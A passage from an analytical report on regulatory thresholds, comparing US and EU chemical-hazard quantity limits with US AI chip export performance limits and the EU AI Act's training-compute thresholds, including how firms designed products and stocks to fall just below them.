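Under the EPA's rules, adding more of a chemical moves a process up a level only if the worst-case release grows enough to reach the public, whereas under Seveso the added quantity alone would move it up. The EPA therefore takes distance to homes into account, but only for listed substances above the threshold.

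The same law has a "general duty clause", which requires anyone handling extremely hazardous substances to identify the dangers and run a safe site, whatever the quantity. This is a standard in Kaplow's sense, not a rule. Operators don't have to file a plan under the clause, so it doesn't give inspectors a list of sites to visit.

### The explosion at West, Texas

On 17 April 2013, a fire broke out at the West Fertilizer Company, which stored and sold farm supplies in the small town of West, Texas. The fire heated ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser, which exploded. The explosion killed twelve emergency responders and three members of the public and injured more than 260 people, according to *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016), the final report of the Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. It also damaged more than 150 buildings outside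 the plant.

The Chemical Safety Board estimated that about 30 tons exploded. Texas Farm Bureau's *Federal report released on West Fertilizer explosion* cites the board for a figure of 40 to 60 tons, not counting fertiliser still in a railcar. The article says all of this exploded, but the figure is more likely to be the stock in the building.

None of this ammonium nitrate counted towards the RMP, because it was not on the EPA's list. The plan that the plant had filed under the program was for its tanks of anhydrous ammonia, a different chemical. Lower thresholds for the listed substances would not have changed this. If the list had included ammonium nitrate with a threshold below the plant's stock, the nearby homes would have kept the plant out of Program 1.

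The board's investigators found the same gap in other federal rules. The Synergist's *CSB* (2016), a news report on the findings, describes a "patchwork" of standards and guidance in which neither the EPA nor the workplace regulator adequately addressed fertilizer-grade ammonium nitrate.

Europe's directive does list ammonium nitrate, but it probably would not have covered this plant either. The lower-tier limit for ordinary fertiliser grade is 1,250 tonnes. The 40 to 60 American tons at West are 36 to 54 tonnes, less than 5 per cent of that limit, and even a full railcar more would have left the total below it. A limit of 10 tonnes would have applied only if the fertiliser had failed the EU's detonation test.

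The disaster depended heavily on conditions that a quantity limit does not cover. Investigators could not establish how the fire began, but the Chemical Safety Board found that the building's structure fed it. The same 50 tons would have been much less likely to explode in a concrete building, away from anything that burns. The board also blamed the accident's severity on the plant's closeness to homes and other buildings, as quoted in Truthout's *Even After 2013 Texas Fertilizer Explosion, Hundreds of Communities Still at Risk* (2016). The blast damaged several buildings, including a nursing home and schools.

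The distance at which an explosion produces a given pressure grows roughly with the cube root of the mass that explodes, so eight times as much ammonium nitrate produces that pressure only twice as far away. A house 300 metres from a 30-tonne explosion is exposed to about the same peak pressure as one 600 metres from a 240-tonne explosion. Building homes twice as far away would protect them about as well as cutting the stock by seven-eighths.

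A separate EPA rule on spills into water combines quantity with distance. According to National Law Review's *EPA Delays Clean Water Act Hazardous Substance Facility Response Plan Requirements* (2026), a site needs a response plan only if it holds at least 1,000 times the reportable release amount of a substance, is within half a mile of navigable water or something that leads to it, such as a drain, and meets one of several criteria for substantial harm. A similar test based on distance to homes could allow a low limit for ammonium nitrate near a town without covering every isolated farm store. But nobody has yet had to comply with the water rule, and in October 2026 the EPA postponed the compliance deadline from June 2027 to June 2030.

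The Chemical Safety Board recommended that the EPA add fertilizer-grade ammonium nitrate to the Risk Management Program (RMP). The EPA left the chemical out when it amended the program in January 2017, and told the board that it planned no immediate action. Ammonium nitrate is still not on the RMP list.

### Toulouse and the limits for ammonium nitrate

Europe had changed its own limits after an explosion on 21 September 2001, when several hundred tonnes of ammonium nitrate blew up in a warehouse at the AZF fertiliser factory in Toulouse, France, killing 31 people and injuring thousands. Unlike the ammonium nitrate at West, the factory was already in the strictest band, the upper tier. It therefore had to analyse its major hazards, but its studies had not examined an explosion in that warehouse. A strict band can fail to prevent an accident if the operator overlooks the danger and inspectors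 do not notice.

The warehouse held material that the factory had rejected for not meeting specifications. Such material can be more likely to explode than good fertiliser, for example because it is contaminated. French courts later concluded that a chlorine compound had contaminated the material in the warehouse, which the company disputed. The EU's limits at the time distinguished two grades of ammonium nitrate but had no separate entry for rejected material. A 2003 amendment increased the number of grades to four.

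| Form of ammonium nitrate | Lower-tier limit (tonnes) | Upper-tier limit (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Compound fertilisers that can keep decomposing once heated | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Ordinary fertiliser grade | 1,250 | 5,000 |
| Technical grade, used for example in explosives | 350 | 2,500 |
| Rejected or returned material, and fertiliser that fails a detonation test | 10 | 50 |

A stock of 300 tonnes is less than a quarter of the lower-tier limit if it is ordinary fertiliser, but six times the upper-tier limit if it is rejected material. The amendment made the proxy more accurate by using the condition of the substance as well as its weight. It would not have helped at West, where the material was ordinary fertiliser in a building that could burn. Lowering the 1,250-tonne limit far enough to cover a plant like West would also cover many farm suppliers whose stores are safe.

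### Do larger stocks mean more accidents?

Limits based on toxicity and dispersion are meant to reflect how bad an accident would be. Elliott, Kleindorfer and Lowe (2003), in *The Role of Hazardousness and Regulatory Practice in the Accidental Release*, studied the separate question of whether sites with larger stocks also have more accidents. They used the accident histories for 1995 to 1999 that sites had to file under the RMP. Of the 15,145 facilities that filed in this first round, 1,173 (7.7 per cent) reported at least one accident.

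The researchers gave each facility a single hazard score:

total hazard = Σ log₂(largest quantity on site ÷ threshold)

The sum includes every listed chemical at the facility. A chemical exactly at its threshold adds nothing, and each doubling above the threshold adds one point. A facility with 10,000 pounds of chlorine (four times the threshold) and 80,000 pounds of anhydrous ammonia (eight times) scores 2 + 3 = 5.

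| Total hazard score | Chance of any accident in the period | Chance of a worker injury |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | Under 4% | About 3–4% |
| 50–150 | About 40% | About 30% |
| 300–400 | Close to 100% | 50–60% |

The estimates for the highest scores are much less certain. But Kleindorfer and colleagues, who summarise the study, report a similar rise for more serious outcomes, such as two or more injuries or property damage above $100,000.

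The score clearly predicts accidents, but quantity may have little to do with it. A facility can score high by holding many chemicals, and each one adds another chance of an accident. Suppose a facility with one chemical at 32 times its threshold, which scores 5, has a 4 per cent chance of an accident. If the chances are independent, a facility with ten such chemicals would score 50 and have a 34 per cent chance, and one with 20 would score 100 and have a 56 per cent chance. These figures are close to the 40 per cent that the researchers observed, even though the quantity of each chemical never changes.

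The logarithm makes the number of chemicals especially important. A facility with one chemical at 1,024 times its threshold scores 10, as does a facility with ten chemicals at twice their thresholds. Seveso adds the ratios directly, so the first facility would score 1,024 and the second 20. The study therefore supports the general idea of comparing stocks with thresholds, but does not test Seveso's sum.

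The chance of an accident also rose with the number of employees, from under 3 per cent at facilities with fewer than ten workers to nearly 30 per cent at those with 1,000, and then levelled off. Head count and the hazard score may both partly measure the amount of activity at a site.

Facilities covered by the federal process-safety standard had many more accidents than others, and their size and hazard scores explained only about half of the excess. In a later analysis of 2,023 facilities owned by 306 companies, Kleindorfer and colleagues found that each doubling of a parent company's debt relative to its equity was associated with a 12 per cent higher risk of injury, after adjusting for head count and hazard. They suggest that indebted owners have less reason to invest in safety because creditors bear more of the losses. A rule based only on quantity would not distinguish careful owners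 from careless ones.

The data also cannot show how many dangerous sites the thresholds miss, because only facilities above a threshold had to file. West's ammonium nitrate would not have appeared in the scores. The data don't settle whether the score predicts the worst disasters, either. Facilities reported 32 worker deaths in the first round and 44 in the second, including 15 from a single accident at a BP refinery in Texas City in 2005. Kleindorfer and colleagues judged the fatal accidents too few to support statistical conclusions.

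### How firms responded

Only 12,065 facilities filed in the next round, in 2004 and 2005, about 20 per cent fewer than in the previous round. Kleindorfer and colleagues attribute much of the fall to owners who reduced or diluted their stocks to get below the thresholds. Others switched to safer materials. Some water-treatment plants, for example, replaced chlorine gas with other disinfectants.

As in California's carbon market, this kind of avoidance can serve the rule's purpose, because a smaller tank of chlorine can poison fewer people. But a plant that halves its stock without using less chlorine needs twice as many deliveries, which moves some of the danger to the roads and to the people unloading the tankers. Kleindorfer and colleagues also warn that facilities calculated their quantities in different ways and that some may have failed to file. If some of the missing facilities kept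 the same stocks, the 20 per cent fall overstates the improvement.

Among the 10,446 facilities that filed both times, hazard scores rose significantly but accident rates fell. Larger stocks were associated with more accidents across facilities, but not within the same facilities over time. Most of the decline was in accidents that injured workers, while the number of accidents with reportable off-site effects did not decrease. The rules may have made these workplaces safer, but facilities may also have changed which accidents they reported.

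### The rules in late 2026

The EPA has revised the program repeatedly since West, mostly by changing what covered facilities must do. In 2017 it added duties on prevention, emergency response and public disclosure. It paused the main ones, then removed or weakened many in 2019 and restored many in 2024. The EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026) would again reduce them. Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026) identifies 14 areas of change and notes that most of the lawsuits over the earlier versions are still pending, though dormant.

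One proposed change would end a requirement for existing facilities to analyse whether they could use safer technology, according to Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Proposed to Revise Its Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). Owners would still have a reason to look for substitutes, since the program doesn't apply to them if they get below a threshold, but that gives little incentive to a plant that holds 50 times the threshold.

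The EPA justifies the cuts partly by saying that specific data do not show that some of the duties reduced accidents. It estimates that the cuts would save companies about $240 million a year. The accident records from the program's first decade are consistent with this argument, but they are too limited to show that the duties failed, especially for rare disasters. In August, the law firm Spencer Fane reported in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) that the comment period had closed and that it expected a final rule later in the year. The EPA had not published one by early December, so the 2024 version remained the law.

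## Performance limits on AI chip exports

The United States restricts sales of AI chips to China according to how fast each chip computes. A slow enough chip needs no export licence, a somewhat faster one may qualify for a simpler procedure, and the fastest need a licence that officials normally refuse. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, sets the limits. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) says China could use AI models trained on advanced chips to improve its weapons and surveillance.

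The first chip limits applied to each chip separately, whereas the chemical limits apply to everything on a site. So a buyer could order any number of chips that fell below the limits.

### Measuring a chip

The main measure is *total processing performance* (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. Shorter numbers are quicker to process, so a chip's raw speed depends on the format. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and 989 trillion on 16-bit ones. Multiplying either speed, in trillions, by its bit length gives roughly 15,800.

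The second measure is *performance density*:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The area includes only the parts of the chip made with fairly modern manufacturing methods. The table gives the results of both formulas for four Nvidia chips, based on their published or reported specifications. It also shows how fast each chip can exchange data with its own memory and with other chips.

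| Chip | Trillions of 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Area (mm²) | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Link to other chips (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 624 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | About 2,000 | 400 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3,350 | 900 |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 4,000 | 900 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 4,800 | 900 |

### The 2022 limits and the A800

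The October 2022 rule required a licence to send a chip to China if its operation rate times bit length was at least 4,800 and it could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. The rule included the second condition because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips must constantly share their results. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) describes a lower band that began at 8 trillion operations or 150 gigabytes a second but carried only anti-terrorism controls.

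Nvidia's leading chip for Chinese customers at the time, the A100, scored 4,992 and had a link of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. About a month after the rule came out, Nvidia announced the A800, which had the same processing performance but a link of 400. It later made the same change to the H100, whose Chinese version, the H800, also had a link of 400.

A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded both limits, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by bringing a chip under either one. It reduced the speed of the link between chips and left their processing power unchanged. This was deliberate bunching, and it took far less work than adding 110 kilograms to a Japanese car.

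### The 2023 limits and the H20

A year later BIS removed link speed from the test (National Law Review, 2023), which brought the A800 and H800 under export controls. BIS also added performance density to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match one restricted chip, a workaround that Baker McKenzie describes.

Suppose a designer cuts an A100 into three equal chips. Each has a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, but the density is still 6.0 because the area has fallen by the same proportion. The 2023 rule puts such a chip in the strict band. Cutting the A100 into four would bring each piece down to 1,248, below every limit in the rule, but the buyer would have to connect four times as many chips.

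For chips designed or marketed for data centres, the bands were:

| Band | Which chips | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | TPP of 4,800 or more, or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of at least 5.92 | Licence required, normally refused |
| Middle | TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92 | Allowed without a licence if the exporter notifies BIS 25 days ahead and BIS does not object |
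| Outside | All others | No licence required under these limits |

The procedure for the middle band, License Exception Notified Advanced Computing, resembles a rebuttable presumption in the exporter's favour, because the sale goes ahead unless officials find a reason to stop it. Gaming chips below 4,800 were exempt from these controls, and faster ones could use the notified exception.

One company complained that only a small group of specialists could understand the 2022 rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security disagreed, but said it had simplified the calculations. Chip designers could still easily aim just below the new limits. Nvidia's H20 had a TPP of 2,368, 32 points below the middle band, and its density of 2.9 was too low to put it in that band by the other route. Nvidia planned two smaller chips at the same time. The L20 had a density of about 3.1, against a limit of 3.2, and the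 L2 had a TPP of 1,544, against a limit of 1,600.

Nvidia made the H20 from the same large piece of silicon as the H100, with most of its arithmetic capacity unavailable. The unused area lowered the chip's performance density, keeping it under the limit that BIS had added to catch small, efficient chips. But the H20 had only 15 per cent of the H100's processing performance, whereas the A800 had kept all of the A100's.

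### What processing performance missed

A chip that is poor for training a model can still be good for running one. A language model generates one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's *weights*, the numbers learned in training, from memory, but it does only about two operations with each weight. When the chip serves few users, it therefore spends most of its time waiting for data from memory.

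Take a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each, or 70 gigabytes. Dividing memory bandwidth by 70 gives the most tokens a second that each chip could write for a single user:

- H100: 48
- H20: 57
- H200: 69

The H20 is about 19 per cent faster than the H100 here, despite having less than a sixth of its TPP.

The H20's advantage shrinks as more people use the chip at once, because the chip can read the weights once for all of them but must do more arithmetic for each additional user. At 140 billion operations a token, the H20 can generate at most about 2,100 tokens a second in total, and the H100 about 14,100. On these figures, the H20 stays ahead until about 44 users share the chip. With 200 users, the H100 would be more than four times as fast. The chips must also read stored data about each conversation from memory, which favours the H20, so the real crossover is probably above 44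 users.

Training processes many tokens together, so its speed depends much more on arithmetic. The 2023 limits were therefore better suited to slowing China's training of new models than to limiting how widely it could use them. The distinction has become less clear because developers now train models partly by having them write many answers and rewarding the good ones, and the H20's memory helps with writing those answers.

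In December 2024, BIS added controls on certain high-bandwidth memory, but these applied to memory sold separately, not to memory already packaged with a processor (Holland & Knight, 2024). The H20 remained outside the limits until April 2025, when the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence for the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory or link bandwidth. The government was using a designation power, as neither the chip's TPP nor the published limits had changed. Nvidia recorded a charge of $4.5 billion, mainly for H20 stock and purchase commitments. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) reports that three months later the government assured Nvidia that it could resume sales.

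### Did the limits slow Chinese training?

One argument that they did is that matching one H100's processing performance takes 6.7 H20s, which at their rated power use almost four times as much electricity. Using more chips also requires more cabling and more work to synchronize them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

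DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, published in December 2024, also contains evidence that a slower link between chips takes up computing capacity and engineering time. V3's engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 for communication between chips, and they had to write special software to hide the delays. Some of this work would have been useful on unrestricted chips too, so the export rule accounts for only part of it.

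The same report is also the best evidence for the opposing view. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in about 2.8 million chip-hours, and the model performed close to leading American models of the time on many tests. Nvidia had designed the H800 to satisfy the 2022 rule. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* describes the 2023 changes as an attempt to stop companies from designing chips to fall just below the thresholds, but by then Chinese companies had been able to buy the A800 for about a year.

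The 2023 rule probably worked better than the 2022 rule. The 2022 limits let Nvidia keep its chips' computing power intact and seem to have restrained training only a little. The 2023 limits forced Nvidia to remove most of what makes a chip useful for training, so redesigning chips to comply no longer defeated the rule's purpose, at least for training. This fits Ito and Sallee's advice to choose a proxy that is expensive to alter. However, nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have trained without limits, and the effect also depends on how many chips they obtained by other routes. In March 2026, according to Reuters, US prosecutors charged three people over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China, including servers full of Nvidia chips.

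Companies had asked the Bureau of Industry and Security for longer notice before new controls took effect. The Bureau replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. A one-year gap between a redesigned chip and the rule that covers it similarly gives buyers time to stockpile.

### A higher line for case-by-case review

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the government (Pillsbury, 2026). The rule that followed on 15 January split the strict band in two but left the threshold for needing a licence unchanged. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider applications case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes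 a second. They still apply a presumption of denial to chips at or above either limit.

BIS appears to have set the limits to fit two existing products. The rule mentions Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, and the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of about 8,000 gigabytes a second.

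| Chip | October 2022 | October 2023 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Licence required | Strict band | Case-by-case review |
| H20 | Outside the limits | Outside the limits | Outside the limits, but subject to a licence under the April 2025 letter |
| H200 | Licence required | Strict band | Case-by-case review |

The H20 and H200 did not exist in October 2022, so their entries in that column show how the rule would have treated them.

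BIS added memory bandwidth to the test. The new policy also covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so a manufacturer cannot design a chip specially for China with a TPP of 20,999 and expect the easier review.

The rules limit quantity as well as performance. A company's total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of what it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. Exports may not delay American orders, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples of each shipment. Routing the chips through the United States also lets the government collect a 25 per cent tariff. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the tariff uses the same performance thresholds.

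BIS approved sales of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips from December 2025 to May 2026, according to congressional data cited by Reuters. If all of them had been H200s, their combined processing performance would have equaled that of about six million H20s. The reviews also depended on how well officials knew the buyers. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* describes a New York Times investigation, which found that one approved buyer, New Matrix, listed an empty building as its address and had owners with ties to a restricted investment firm.

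Few of the approved chips reached mainland China, mostly because of the Chinese government. In July a US official told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that deliveries began in August, but that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), while China encouraged its technology companies to buy domestic processors. Nvidia, which had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation in China the previous quarter, then stopped shipping them there without explaining why.

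The US limits were therefore no longer the main constraint on these sales. Supporters of the looser rule had argued that keeping American firms out of China would help their Chinese competitors. China's reluctance to accept the chips suggests that loosening the limits was not enough for American firms to keep the Chinese market, though it could also mean that the earlier limits had already pushed China towards its own suppliers.

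### Country tiers in the diffusion rule

Any limit on a product's performance is weaker if the buyer can resell the product or rent it out. The Biden administration's diffusion rule, issued in January 2025, therefore put buyers into bands. It used the existing performance limits to decide which chips it covered, then limited how many of them a buyer could have based on where the buyer was located and headquartered.

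| Tier | Countries | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 close allies | No cap for trusted buyers |
| Middle | Most of the world | 790 million TPP for each country over 2025 to 2027, with some exceptions |
| Third | China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes | Licence applications normally refused |

Each middle-tier country's cap was equal to about 50,000 H100s. A small buyer could order up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without needing a licence or using up any of its country's cap. Companies that met security requirements could get much more. One headquartered in the middle tier could have built up the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s in a country by the end of 2027. Large operators from allied countries could build data centres elsewhere without separate licences, but had to keep at least three-quarters of their computing power in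 the first tier and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it.

Because the cap was counted in TPP instead of chips, a country could not get around it by ordering faster models. But the cap would have allowed only about 22,000 B200s, and fewer chips of each faster generation after that.

A buyer's country is a rough proxy for the risk that chips will reach China. Poland and Switzerland were in the middle tier, along with countries that American officials considered much more likely to be used for smuggling. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from industry and US allies.

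BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. But the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March. Companies were unsure which older controls still applied, and BIS had to issue guidance in May 2026 confirming that Chinese-headquartered firms still needed licences for their sites in other countries, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains.

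### Rented computing and the rules in late 2026

During those 18 months, data centres in countries such as Singapore could buy advanced chips without a licence and rent them to Chinese companies. BIS had advised that selling computing power was a service, not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally rescinded the diffusion rule and required a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies, or those from other embargoed countries, access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays an estimate that this is about 750 H100s or H200s, which matches their TPP of 15,832 each. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS counts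 linked data centres together if they work as a single pool, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting the chips between them. Europe's chemical law adds up amounts for the same purpose.

Access to 12 million TPP is still enough for serious training. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s, so a Chinese developer using 757 H100s could repeat that training in about five months without crossing the threshold. It would have to rent them in a larger data centre, though, because BIS says a separate, older control already applies where a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power.

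The rule also kept part of the diffusion rule's approach to buyers, but not its national volume caps. Exporters now need licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sales monthly, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

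Data centres that already exceeded the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. BIS is taking comments until 19 January, and lawyers expect companies to question the threshold and how it combines sites. Companies may also question the agency's authority to regulate the rental of computing power. WilmerHale points out that BIS had backed a bill to extend its powers over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation.

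## The European Union's training-compute thresholds

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI models by *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them, whereas the United States limits how fast a buyer's chips can compute. Training compute is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), which are single calculations such as additions or multiplications. Because every operation adds to the total, a developer cannot stay below a threshold by using fewer chips for longer.

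The rules cover *general-purpose* models, which can do many kinds of tasks and be built into other firms' products. Two cut-offs in training compute create three bands.

| Training compute | Usual status | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²³ FLOP | Outside the general-purpose rules | None under these rules |
| Above 10²³, up to 10²⁵ | General-purpose, if the model generates language, or makes images or video from text | Technical documentation, information for firms that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content |
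| Above 10²⁵ | General-purpose with systemic risk | The same, plus testing the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against cyberattack |

Only the higher threshold is in the EU AI Act itself. *Article 51* presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The lower threshold comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission will enforce the Act but do not bind companies.

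The Commission based the lower figure on a passage in the Act's preamble, which treats models as general-purpose if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data. Training a model of that size typically takes about 10²³ FLOP, but compute also depends on the amount of training data. Of the eight models the Commission examined, one with 3.8 billion parameters fell below the line, while one with 600 million was above it because its developer used eleven times as much text. The Commission therefore calls the figure indicative. The rules exclude a model that can only transcribe speech, even if it was trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, and cover an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10²³.

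Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties in the middle band. They lose this exemption if the model has systemic risk, so crossing the 10²⁵ threshold adds more duties for them than for other developers.

### Notification, rebuttal and designation

A model's *provider*, usually the company that developed it, must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will. Companies reserve chips well before they use them, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. A provider that expects to stay below the threshold has to keep checking, because any later training by the same company counts towards the total.

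In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) examined when a company can be said to know that its model will cross the threshold. One to three months before training, estimates of the compute it will use still carry considerable uncertainty. They become reliable once the company commits its chips, usually in the last few weeks before training. Erben and colleagues recommend an initial notice at that point and fuller ones after training, because a regulator can learn little about a model's risks before it is trained.

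This timing also makes the presumption hard to rebut. A provider can argue in its notification that the model does not have high-impact capabilities, but it must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast test results, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The provider cannot argue that its safeguards make a highly capable model safe, because the Commission treats safeguards as part of compliance. In the reservoir example, an owner could argue that his reservoir was too small to cause a serious flood, but not that he had built a strong dam.

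The Commission expects the level of capability that counts as "high impact" to rise as the most advanced models improve. A new model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have been among the leaders in 2023 but probably not in 2026, so its provider would now have a better case for relief. Rebuttals could therefore have some of the same effect as raising the cut-off, but the Commission would have to judge each one separately.

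The Commission can also designate a model below the cut-off as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the model's capabilities and number of users. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission can use designation to correct missed cases only if someone notices them, and a provider that stays below 10²⁵ has no duty to notify it.

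The Commission can change the threshold by adopting a *delegated act*, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member governments can block. Under Article 51, the Commission "shall" do this when necessary for the threshold to reflect the state of the art, including developments such as algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms favour a lower threshold because developers can reach the same capability with less compute, while more efficient hardware favours a higher one because large training runs become cheaper and more developers cross the threshold.

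### Models modified by another company

Under the guidelines, a company that further trains an existing model becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone can download, with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so another company would have to add more than about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the company cannot determine or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of the relevant cut-off, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. A company that becomes the provider of a modified systemic-risk model also takes on the systemic-risk duties.

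The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently be this large. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta's own fine-tuning of Llama on example answers took only about 1 per cent as much compute as the main training run. They also cite an estimate that DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of the total compute for its R1 model on later training that improved its reasoning. That is a quarter of the compute used before it, which is below the one-third threshold, so an outside company could have made the same improvement without becoming a provider. The rule may therefore miss important modifications.

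The indicative test also leaves a gap just below the main threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another trains it further with 2.5 × 10²⁴. The total, 1.15 × 10²⁵, exceeds the threshold, but neither company would have to notify because the addition is less than a third of the original. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring notification whenever the combined total is reasonably certain to exceed the threshold.

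### Estimating the total

Developers can estimate training compute from the model's design. For each token of training text, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to improve the parameters. This gives

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

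6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is nearly four times the higher cut-off. The formula leaves out some of the extra computation needed for long texts. When Erben and colleagues included it, they got 4.06 × 10²⁵, about 6 per cent more.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

*Utilisation* is the share of the chips' peak speed that the developer achieves, typically between 20 and 60 per cent. Meta reported about 30.8 million hours of H100 use for this model and utilisation of around 40 per cent. The H100's peak speed is 989 trillion operations a second, so this method gives about 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 16 per cent more than the first method.

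The European total counts every operation equally, whatever its bit length, unlike an American TPP figure. A developer that switches to 8-bit numbers may finish training sooner, but the switch does not change its European total.

Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training compute should be calculated from the active parameters, because the unused ones require almost no arithmetic. This gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the higher cut-off. Counting every parameter would inflate the figure to 6 × 10²⁵, six times the cut-off. V3 is in the middle band despite its strong performance, unless the Commission designates it.

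Providers may use any method that they judge accurate to within 30 per cent. This margin is small compared with the hundredfold range of the middle band, but it matters near a threshold. A company that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP might have used up to 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the 10²⁵ threshold.

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They propose requiring providers to report both results and use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. If the methods gave 9 × 10²⁴ and 1.15 × 10²⁵, the mean would be just over 10²⁵ and the provider would have to notify. Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider could choose the method with the lower result.

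### Synthetic data, distillation and merged models

The law counts "cumulative" compute, so providers must include more than the main training run. If they train a model on *synthetic data*, meaning data generated by another model or an earlier version of the same one, they must generally count the operations used to generate it, including those used for examples they discard. If a model writes 100 examples and the developer keeps the best ten, the operations for all 100 count.

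In *distillation*, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. For example, a developer might have Llama 3.1 405B write 10 trillion tokens, then train a model with 8 billion parameters on them. The compute used to train the larger model does not count toward the small model's total.

| Step | Calculation | FLOP | Counts towards the small model's total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Llama | 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | No |
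| Writing the data | 2 × 405 billion × 10 trillion | 8.1 × 10²⁴ | Yes, unless the data are public |
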